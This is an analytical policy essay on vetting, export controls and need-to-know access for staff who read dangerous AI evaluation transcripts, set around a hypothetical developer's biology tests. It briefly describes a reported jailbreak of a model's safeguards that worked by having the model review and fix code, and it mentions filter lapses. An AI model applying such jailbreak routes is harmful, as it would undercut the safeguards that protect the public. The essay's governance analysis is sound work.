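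| Counter-Terrorist Check | Adds criminal and security-service records | Posts or sites of interest to terrorists |
| Security Check | Adds a review of finances | Regular access to Secret material |
| Developed Vetting | Adds a long interview, referees and a detailed financial review | Frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material |

As in the United States, an individual needs a sponsor. Departments usually expect three years' residence in the UK for the Counter-Terrorist Check, five for the Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, although they can make exceptions. Residence matters because the checks draw largely on British records, which contain little about recent arrivals.

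The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, seems to set its entry requirement fairly low on this scale. In its 2025 job adverts, the institute typically required the baseline standard, strongly preferred people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check, and asked for a higher level only where the role needed one. Someone joining the institute could therefore start technical work with much less vetting than a US contractor needs to read a Secret document. The institute may require more vetting for its chemical and biological testers, but the standard wording in the adverts does not specify this.

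### What AI companies are known to do

A US employer typically pays a screening firm to confirm a job candidate's identity, degrees and past jobs and to search criminal records. AI companies can do this for everyone and screen people who will handle dangerous material more closely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not published the checks they apply to staff who read weapons-related transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell whether a biology evaluator gets more screening than a salesperson.

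The phrase "regular-clearance" in Anthropic's promise about risk reports almost certainly refers to an internal level of access, not to a government clearance.

Job adverts offer a little more evidence. The contractor rule forbids companies from using their facility clearances for advertising or promotion but lets them advertise posts that need a personal clearance. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic advertised some posts for people with active clearances, mainly for work with government customers. Such an advert is good evidence about the post it describes, but not about the people who test commercial models for biological risk. Anthropic's 2024 nuclear test with the NNSA, by contrast, took place in a top secret environment. The contractor rule defines access as the "ability and opportunity" to learn classified information, so any Anthropic employee who could see the screens would normally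 have needed a clearance.

OpenAI also advertised in 2024 for an investigator of insider risk, the risk that an employee steals or leaks something. This suggests that the company took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show what the investigator monitors or what happens to an employee who comes under suspicion. Cleared contractors must put a named, cleared official in charge of their insider-risk programme. None of the three AI companies has published enough detail about an insider-risk programme to compare it with that requirement.

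### Why a company cannot copy the government's checks

Northmere cannot use the clearance system for the material it most needs to protect. The transcript from its own biology trial is unclassified, so no agency can sponsor a clearance just because someone needs to read it. Northmere could hire people who already hold clearances for other work, but it would have no right to see their investigation files, and hiring only such people would exclude many capable virologists who have never worked for the government.

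Federal agencies can request criminal-history information for national security checks under a law that requires the person's written consent and restricts how agencies use the results. Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures* describes how the Transportation Security Administration is starting to use this route for transport workers. A private employer cannot use it, even if the recruit consents. It also cannot search intelligence files, where evidence of a link to a foreign intelligence service would most likely be.

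Federal law limits how companies can screen their staff. It bars most private employers from using lie detectors, restricts medical questions before a job offer, and requires written permission for a commercial background report. The government's security clearance questionnaire can ask about psychological treatment, and some intelligence agencies use polygraphs. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, while an employee who lies to an AI developer would usually lose their job.

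It is also uncertain how much protection a company would gain by copying more of the clearance system. GAO found that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees clearances, tracked whether agencies met their speed targets but did not assess progress on its other performance goals. There is therefore little public evidence of how well the process identifies people who will later betray a trust. An audit of the Transportation Security Administration's programme found simpler failures, including airport workers who received security badges before their checks were complete. Northmere could avoid that mistake without any official database by finishing its screening before giving a new contractor access to the helpful-only model.

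### The offer of government help in NSPM-11

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump in June 2026, directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence, jointly testing defences and improving data centre security.

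The memorandum commits the agencies to very little. They must develop partnerships, which may include vetting, but the memorandum does not define vetting. An agency might advise Northmere on its interview questions or check recruits' names against government records. Checking records would be far more useful, but the memorandum does not change the laws on who may see them. The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, and the memorandum does not require them to publish the arrangements.

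Its main purpose is to protect the technology, including from "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on another's outputs. It would probably also protect evaluation results, because the same employees often have access to both. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in the law journal Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that vetting based on individual risk would let US companies keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad while protecting national security. The partial reprint in Homeland Security Newswire applies this to testing, where a weapons or cyber evaluation could release export-controlled information to whoever runs it. A week after the memorandum, the government restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, which gives companies a strong reason to want individual vetting instead.

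The argument is persuasive for a foreign researcher who has spent ten years in California, but weaker for one who arrived last month, because US records would contain little about her and a clean result would mean little. The British residence rules address the same problem.

Government help could also be unfair to the person under review. A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance normally gets reasons and a chance to answer them. NSPM-11 provides no such procedure and states that it creates no enforceable rights. If an agency privately advised Northmere against hiring a virologist, she might never find out, and Northmere could not check whether the agency had confused her with someone else.

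## Citizenship and export-control limits on staff

US export law restricts people mainly by citizenship, whereas vetting examines an employee's own record. The law also covers some unclassified technical information, so an AI company may need a government licence before a foreign employee can read an evaluation transcript, even if her vetting found no problems.

### Foreign persons and deemed exports

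The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. BIS defines a "foreign person", or "foreign national", as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a term that includes refugees and people granted asylum. The definition therefore covers a British citizen on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card.

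BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats releasing controlled "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, called a deemed export. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use an item on the government's control list. The deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a national laboratory in California, counts reading or discussing a specification as a release, even if the company does not hand over a file.

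Weapons and other defence articles come under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which define foreign persons in the same way as the EAR. Under the EAR, a release to a foreign person is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, whereas under the ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, it is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship.

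### One transcript and three readers

Suppose a transcript from Northmere's tests of N4 contains accurate production details for an item on the EAR's control list. Three evaluators in the company's California office want to read it.

The first is a US citizen, and Northmere can show it to him without a licence. The second is a Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident last year. Northmere can show it to her too, because the law no longer counts her as a foreign person. (A security clearance is stricter, since normally only citizens are eligible.)

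The third evaluator was born in China, later became a Canadian citizen and now works in California on a visa. If she opens the transcript, Northmere has exported its contents to Canada, which may not require a licence, depending on the item. But if N4 had described part of a missile guidance system, the ITAR would probably apply, and her former Chinese citizenship would count as well. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so Northmere would probably have to keep the transcript from her.

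The second and third evaluators could have grown up on the same street and have the same relatives in Shanghai, differing only in their immigration status. If the transcript contained only general biology, all three evaluators could read it.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government went further and restricted foreign nationals' access to whole models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public days earlier. It offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a much smaller group. On 12 June the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to stop any foreign national, including the company's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

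Strictly speaking, the department had imposed a licence requirement, using an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not restrict. Anthropic had no licence and could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. NDTV, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the company had less than 90 minutes' notice and that managers gave staff several different explanations.

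The letter did not specify the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. NDTV traced the discovery to researchers at Amazon, whose findings officials reportedly considered serious. According to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), officials were also reportedly concerned that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5.

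Neither reason explains very well why the order covered Anthropic's own staff. A jailbreak is useful to someone blocked by the safeguards, but an evaluator with a helpful-only model does not need one. The idea of restricting foreign staff predated the jailbreak, however. Gold, in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*, quotes a source who said that early discussions of the June executive order on AI had included a ban on foreign nationals working on such models, though the ban never reached a draft.

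More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government on 14 June to lift the order. According to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), they argued that Anthropic's models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting software flaws, that Chinese models were only months behind, and that the order took useful tools away from defenders.

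On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) cites a source who put the list at more than 100 companies and institutions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter contained no exemption for Fable 5. For four days, an Anthropic engineer on a work visa could apparently use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which has more safeguards.

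Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols and future releases, and report malicious activity. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* adds that Anthropic promised to add new filters for harmful cyber requests and give the government early access to its models. None of the reported commitments restricts foreign staff.

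Published accounts of the order concern use of the models and do not mention stored transcripts. Between 12 and 26 June, a foreign evaluator at Anthropic could not have run a new test on Mythos 5, but she could probably still have read the previous month's transcripts unless they contained controlled technology. Anthropic has not said publicly how it handled such transcripts.

### When the test is itself an export

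An evaluator asks a helpful-only model for dangerous details and reads its answers. Khawam and Schnabel, who favour vetting foreign staff individually, argue that a weapons or cyber evaluation could therefore release controlled information to the person running it. On this view, the company has an export-control problem even if the model itself is not controlled.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, working with an ITAR specialist, used straightforward questions to test models from four leading US developers on several categories of defence articles. Every model gave answers in at least one category that would probably count as controlled technical data. The testers did not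 build anything to check the answers, so the result is a proof of concept.

In that case, the company that decides who may use the model is the most likely exporter. It can face civil penalties even if it never meant to export anything. Staff access adds to the risk because internal models may be more capable than the public ones and may lack their safeguards.

Northmere cannot label N4's answers in advance, the way a manufacturer can label a controlled drawing before anyone opens it. Deciding whether an answer is controlled can take an expert hours, and the evaluator will have read it by then.

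A cyber evaluation could raise the same problem. BIS defines "intrusion software" as software that is specially designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The attack that N4 wrote against water-plant software could easily fit this definition. Letting a foreign evaluator read the attack's source code might have counted as an export, but whether Northmere needed a licence also depends on the control list and its exceptions.

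The argument is weaker when the model's answers are wrong. Controlled technology is information necessary to make or use something, and a design that would fail hardly meets that definition. Reviewers found errors in Mythos 5.1's answers, so some alarming transcripts may not be controlled. But Northmere cannot know before a test which answers will be wrong. Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs when Just Security published the argument, so it remains a plausible but unconfirmed reading of the rules.

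### Published information and fundamental research

eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts from the EAR unclassified information that is available to the public without limits on sharing it further, for example in an open library or on a public website. An evaluation transcript that added nothing to textbooks or a simple web search would probably qualify. The ITAR's equivalent is narrower and depends on release through particular channels, such as bookshops and public libraries.

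Just Security's article objects that a model can combine scattered facts into something that no source contains, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. This is convincing when the model has worked out something new, but less so when it has only gathered published facts, because the EAR's exemption does not mention compilations. Judge Warren gave weight to the skill of combining public facts in the *Progressive* case, but he was applying the Atomic Energy Act.

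The other exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. BIS's *§ 734.8 “Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* requires that the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exemption no longer applies to a result if a company decides to keep it restricted, for example by putting a transcript in the Frontier Model Forum's private tier. It also doesn't cover controlled information given to the researchers for their work, so a threat model containing such details would still need protection.

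Berkeley Lab tells its scientists that the exemption applies only if they have accepted no citizenship-based restrictions on who may join the research team. A developer that admitted only citizens to an evaluation team to avoid an export violation could therefore weaken its claim that the work was exempt.

In practice the exemptions cover the system card but not the withheld transcripts. Northmere could remove most transcripts from the EAR's scope by posting them on its website, but that would defeat the purpose of withholding them. A document that isn't exempt is controlled only if it contains technology on the control list, and headline scores and release memos rarely would.

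### Should companies simply require citizenship?

A citizenship rule is easy to apply. Northmere could check an evaluator's status from her documents in minutes, whereas judging her loyalty might take months and the judgment might still be wrong. The rule would also deal with the problem of unpredictable answers, because no transcript could become a deemed export if no foreign person read one. A foreign government may also have more power over its own citizens, particularly those with family at home. According to Reuters, US officials say they worry that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse advanced models.

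The main drawback of these limits is the loss of researchers. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. They also cite a survey by MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, which found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These figures overstate how many people a ban would exclude, since many are now citizens or permanent residents and some are Americans who studied abroad, and no AI company publishes figures for its own staff. But even a small loss could matter on an evaluation team that needs a specialist in one family of viruses.

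Nationality is also a poor guide to who will leak something. The permanent resident in the Northmere example may have closer ties to China than the Canadian, yet only the Canadian might need a licence. Under one ITAR exemption, nationality alone does not bar someone from defence data if the employer screens for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties. The exemption applies to foreign companies that receive US defence data, so Northmere could copy the screening but could not rely on the exemption.

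Lutnick's letter of 26 June also suggests that the nationality of Anthropic's foreign employees was never the main concern. He exempted them as a group two weeks after the department had shut them out as a group, though he may have had unpublished evidence about their reliability.

Anti-discrimination law limits what a company may do on its own initiative. The term "protected individual" in the export rules comes from a section of US immigration law that forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or fire. That section protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. If Northmere accepted only citizens for a biology evaluator job, it would probably break that law by turning away a refugee to whom it could lawfully show every transcript. The law makes an exception where a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship,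 but the deemed-export rule does not require it. People on work visas lack this protection, but civil rights law still protects them from national-origin discrimination, so a company that singled out Chinese-born staff without a legal requirement would also be taking a risk.

### Vetting according to access

Khawam and Schnabel's middle course builds on the technology control plan, a written procedure that defence firms and universities already use to decide who may see controlled information. BIS looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

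Under a tiered system, screening would depend on what each employee can access. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who can move a model's raw weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or disable its safeguards would face a process closer to a clearance investigation, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks. An evaluator with a helpful-only model seems to belong somewhere between the last two groups, since someone else has already removed the model's safeguards.

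Most leading US developers have their headquarters in California, where state law complicates deeper background checks. An employer that commissions an investigative report from an outside firm must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show candidates their own counterintelligence assessments. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state requirements for a narrow set of jobs. Either change would make it harder for the candidate to correct a mistake.

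Vetting cannot replace a licence where the law requires one. Each licence application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Exceptions under the EAR let companies release some technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Because the policy under the ITAR is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies would probably have to exclude them from certain weapons evaluations.

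Their proposal would therefore keep most jobs at an AI company open to foreign researchers while still limiting some evaluation teams by nationality. This is a reasonable compromise if the restricted work is narrow. It is much less reasonable if cautious lawyers treat every biology or cyber test as possible weapons work, which they might well do while the agencies offer no guidance.

Khawam and Schnabel asked the government to publish a general framework so that companies would not have to infer the rules from a letter to one firm. The withdrawal on 30 June applied only to the two Anthropic models, and the department could send a similar letter about others. As of mid-August 2026, the EAR's exemption for published information still had no provision for AI outputs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not said publicly whether they have technology control plans or restrict evaluation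 transcripts by nationality.

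## Need-to-know lists and the make-up of evaluation teams

Vetting and nationality rules narrow a company's staff to people who may lawfully read an evaluation result and probably would not leak it. Most of them do not need to read it, so someone still has to identify the few who do.

### How the US government narrows access after clearance

The need-to-know rule requires anyone holding a classified document to decide whether the person asking for it needs it for an official task, even if that person has the right clearance. The US rule for contractors places this duty on every cleared employee. If an agency had classified Northmere's threat model, a junior virologist with a copy would have to refuse a general who didn't need it for an official task.

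Few junior employees would enjoy refusing a request for information, and whoever holds the information may know little about the requester's work. Agencies therefore keep a list of who may read the most sensitive material. They hold it in compartments, which are named bodies of information open only to people individually admitted to them. One kind of compartment is the special access program, which President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows only six senior officials, or their principal deputies, to create. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules would not protect it. The order also directs agencies to keep the number of readers reasonably small and to review each program every year.

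Suppose an agency puts its tests of AI models' nuclear capabilities in such a compartment. A manager nominates a physicist and writes down which task she needs access for. If the official in charge approves, a security officer briefs her on what she must protect, which insiders call being "read in". She signs another agreement, and her name goes on an access roster that colleagues can check before they talk in front of her. When her task ends, the officer debriefs her and takes her name off the roster. She will remember what she has already read, so removal only limits what she learns afterwards.

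The Energy Department divides nuclear-weapons data in a similar way. One of its categories, Sigma 20, covers crude and improvised nuclear devices, the subject most likely to come up in a test of how useful an AI model would be to terrorists. A physicist with a Q clearance still needs separate approval to read Sigma 20 data.

### What AI companies have made public

OpenAI has the best-known list at an AI company. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, describes the company's "information tenting" policy. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that staff had to be formally read in, and that the system separated even senior people by project and slowed collaboration.

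One person familiar with the policy complained to the *Financial Times*, "You either had everything or nothing." This describes a compartment with no need-to-know limits inside it. Admitted employees could apparently see a good deal that their tasks did not require, while employees outside the compartment could not get even a single score they needed. OpenAI has since refined the approach, according to Maginative.

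OpenAI seems to have made these changes mainly to prevent theft by competitors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. The changes show that OpenAI can run a project list, but it has not said whether it keeps one for weapons-related transcripts.

Anthropic has published more of its intentions. Its non-binding plan from October 2024, still on its website in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), proposed several internal clearance levels, data classification and separate permissions for each role. The plan gives training techniques as an example of what these measures would protect, but does not mention evaluation transcripts.

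Until July 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to share unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4 narrowed this commitment to a minimum of 200 employees. Anthropic explains in the changelog that some information may be both important to the risk assessment and sensitive enough to need "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows.

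Companies disclose very little about who may use a helpful-only model. Since 2024 Anthropic has described its safeguards for internal use and safety testing in its policy as a combination of access controls and monitoring, without giving the number of users. In the same policy, it recommends much stricter limits for the whole industry once AI can automate AI research. Even a malicious employee with the greatest possible access should then gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and the limits should apply to the chief executive too. Anthropic presents this as a goal it cannot promise to meet alone. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not said how many of their employees can use a helpful-only model.

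The specialist teams are small. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, had about fifteen people, according to press reports in 2025. A team of that size can keep a short need-to-know list without much paperwork, but it may have only one person who understands a given family of viruses.

### Who must receive the results

Company safety frameworks are clearer about accountability at the top of the organisation. All twelve that METR compared in December 2025 include some form of it, such as oversight by a board or an outside party.

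Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, internal experts draft a risk report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive both and decide whether to approve the report. They must then promptly send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors. The trustees also get regular briefings on capability evaluations. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

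OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gives the central role to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from across the company. The group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on who is responsible for managing risk, but OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version, which may change these roles.

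Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is less specific. Before general release of a model that has reached a danger threshold, an appropriate internal governance body must accept the safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable.

All of these rules set a minimum. They name people who must receive a conclusion but, unlike a government roster, don't exclude anyone else. A company could follow its framework whether it let all its staff read the transcripts or only the people who wrote the report.

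### The MIRI and Conjecture policies

Two smaller organisations tried secrecy by default before the large developers had safety frameworks. Both worried about ideas that might speed up AI development, so their policies covered research insights more than weapons information.

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that worked on the theory of making advanced AI safe, announced that it would keep most of its results internal. Under *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), these results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, argued that nobody could tell in advance whether a given insight would only make AI safer or would also make it more powerful. He also reported that researchers held back from ideas they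 might later have to suppress, and thought more freely in closed retreats where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside.

MIRI's policy was meant to make sharing within the organisation easier by letting researchers tell colleagues about an idea first and judge its dangers later, before anyone published it. With a need-to-know list, someone must judge the danger before a colleague hears anything.

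Soares expected substantial drawbacks for MIRI, which would find it harder to recruit, get less criticism from visiting researchers, and have less to show donors. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the experiment was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

The research programme behind MIRI's nondisclosure policy produced rather little, and at the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders concluded that it had largely failed. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI made policy and communications its main focus. Because much of the research stayed private, outsiders cannot tell whether more criticism would have saved the programme or exposed its problems sooner.

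Conjecture, a London AI company, published an internal policy in July 2022 that looks more like a set of compartments. Staff labelled each project secret, private or public. They could share a secret project only with selected individuals and a private one only with selected groups. They took doubtful cases to the project leader or an appointed coordinator. Conjecture seems never to have published an assessment of how the policy worked.

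### An access list for the biology evaluation

Northmere could draw up a list for its test of N4 by asking what each person would do with each item. In the illustrative table below, "Part" means an edited version or an extract, and "Ask" means the person can read the item after giving a reason, which the company records.

| Item | Tester | Model trainer | Safeguards engineer | Executive | Board member | Contractor |
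|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scores by task | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Ask | No |
| Transcripts | Yes | No | Part | Ask | Ask | Part |
| Elicitation method | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part | No |
| Threat model | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Memo | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The tester here is a member of the biology team assigned to N4. She needs all six items because she writes questions from the threat model, improves the elicitation, reads the transcripts, calculates both sets of scores and checks the memo against them. A colleague who tests N4 for cyberattack capabilities would get only the headline result.

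The model trainer needs the headline result because a crossed threshold affects how Northmere should handle the next model. He gets task scores grouped into broad subjects, since exact scores would tempt him to train towards the test. He gets no transcripts, because the test questions in them could end up in his training data. He can see general elicitation techniques such as tool use, which he may well have helped to develop, but not the biology prompts. He also gets a list, drawn from the threat model, of subjects to filter out of the training data. He sees the memo's verdict and any conditions on further training.

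The safeguards engineer builds the filters. She uses the headline result to decide how strict they must be and the task scores to see where N4 is most helpful. She gets selected transcripts as examples of dangerous answers, but with the virologists' corrections removed, because a filter does not need them to recognise a dangerous answer. She sees the full elicitation method because attackers will try the same techniques. Her extract from the threat model covers the stages where N4 helps. She reads the whole memo so that she can object if it relies on a filter that does not work.

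The executive reads the headline result, the task scores and the memo in full because he decides whether to release N4. He probably can't judge virology, so he reads transcripts only when his experts disagree about them. He needs to know how hard the staff tried to raise the score, which he can learn from a summary of the elicitation. A summary of the threat model can cover the attacker and the difficult stages and leave out the most promising routes.

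A board member checks the executive's judgement. She gets the headline result, the memo and any written objections from staff. She also gets short versions of the elicitation method and threat model, for the same reasons the executive does. She can ask for task scores or transcripts and have an independent specialist read them for her. Because she oversees Northmere's managers, they should not be able to refuse her request.

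The contractor is an outside virologist who grades the participants' plans and later corrects some transcripts. She must not see the headline result, task scores or memo while she is grading, because they could bias her marks, and she does not need them afterwards. She sees only the transcripts assigned to her. She does not need to know the elicitation method, and she needs only the part of the threat model that covers her specialism.

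Some readers of evaluation results are AI models. The contents list of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", and Anthropic has also used a model to grade evaluation transcripts. Northmere would have to put any AI reviewer on its need-to-know list and make sure that the files the reviewer reads do not later become training data.

### Separating testers from trainers

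Trainers have an interest in a result that lets the company release their model. Even an honest trainer who has read N4's weak answers may write exercises that resemble the test, which would make the next score unreliable. Both are good reasons to keep trainers and evaluators apart.

But trainers often know best how to get a model to perform. A separate team might elicit N4's capabilities poorly and report 0.58 when the model can reach 0.81, and underestimating is the more dangerous error. Trainers who never hear about a jump in the biology score also cannot connect it to a change they made in the training data.

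OpenAI's recent reorganisation shows how much the make-up of evaluation teams can matter, though some of the facts are disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this, but says that separate research leaders cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

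Dividing the work by subject suits need-to-know, because cyber specialists have no obvious reason to read biology transcripts. The Next Web notes that this division can put risk analysis closer to the engineering, and that warnings sent to a central team may be filed without being acted on. But fewer people can compare results across subjects, and a tester inside a product team may find it harder to delay the product. OpenAI has not said which of these leaders can open the underlying transcripts.

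People also move between the groups. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from training and inference (running finished models), to safety and security work in 2026 and was moving more than 100 others. Former trainers bring elicitation skills that testers lack. But if they keep their old access, they can both see the test questions and train models on them, so a transfer should remove old permissions as well as add new ones.

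For Northmere, separate managers and separate question sets are probably enough. Trainers could help improve elicitation methods on practice questions, and testers could then use the improved methods on questions the trainers have never seen.

### Mixing cleared and uncleared staff

Northmere's own biology trial needs no cleared staff. But if an agency runs a classified nuclear test on N4, only cleared staff with a need to know can read the result. Northmere then has two groups working on the same model with different knowledge of its dangers.

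Suppose the agency tells two cleared physicists at Northmere that N4 answered a classified question correctly. They cannot tell the safeguards engineer which answer was right, so she may spend a month strengthening the wrong filter. The physicists could also reveal something without speaking, because colleagues may notice that they have suddenly lost interest in one line of questions.

Intelligence agencies handle a similar problem by writing a less sensitive version of a report below a "tear line", so that they can share only that part. An agency could similarly give Northmere an unclassified instruction, such as to block a broad subject. The engineer could act on it without learning why, but she could not tell whether it was too broad or had missed something.

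The choice of cleared people therefore matters more than their number. If both are testers, nobody who builds filters or decides on releases will understand the result. The senior manager's clearance does not solve this, because clearance alone does not admit them to a compartment. Northmere would do better to nominate one tester, one safeguards engineer and one executive with the authority to stop a release.

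### Using outside experts

Few AI companies employ enough virologists or weapons specialists to design these tests alone. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes working with external experts on detailed threat models. Coulton's *OpenAI* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI planned a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders. Expert judgement can change a decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites both expert assessments and internal tests as grounds for concluding that the company could not rule out critical abilities in its Astra model.

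Outside experts make the list longer and harder to control. They may later advise a competitor, and the company knows less about them than about its own staff. Northmere can reduce the risk by showing each expert only one stage of the route, but an expert on growing a pathogen might be the one who would notice that the previous stage is unrealistic. So at least one outsider should probably read the whole threat model. Embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, could fill this role. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with some.

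"Contractor" also covers people with much less specialised jobs. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's description of workers, hired through data platforms, who compare model answers and help with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a lapse in its bioweapon filters that concerned contractors' chats with its models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February risk report had not considered this route, and the company later downgraded that report's verdict. Choosing carefully which virologists to list would not have helped, because the gap was in a group that the risk assessment had overlooked.

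### The cost of a short list

A short list lowers both the chance of a leak and the chance that someone notices a mistake. Suppose each qualified reader of a memo has a 10% chance of spotting a serious error and a 0.1% chance of leaking the memo within a year. If they act independently, five readers have a 41% chance of catching the error and a 0.5% chance of a leak. With twenty readers, the chances are 88% and 2%. With 200, someone will almost certainly catch the error, but the chance of a leak rises to 18%.

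These numbers are invented, and real colleagues tend to miss the same things, but the example shows why one list cannot suit every item. Twenty readers may be right for a memo whose leak would embarrass the company. For a transcript that could help someone make a weapon, even a 2% chance of a leak is hard to accept, so a few readers with different specialisms would be better than many with the same one.

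Governments have learned that narrow lists can keep information from people who need it. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the 2001 attacks on the United States, concluded in 2004 that agencies had failed to share information that might have helped them find some of the hijackers. It criticised need-to-know for assuming that officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. An AI company faces the same difficulty, because a safeguards engineer who doesn't know that N4 has become good at one stage of a weapons route cannot ask to see the evidence.

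Withholding results from other staff can do harm even when decision-makers have access to everything. An executive can weigh the evidence without every engineer reading it, and Anthropic's leaders receive their colleagues' criticism with each risk report. But decision-makers mostly see reports, and whoever writes a report chooses which transcripts to describe. Executives also have commercial reasons to release a model and little time to look for errors in virology. If the evidence is classified, they may not be allowed to see it at all.

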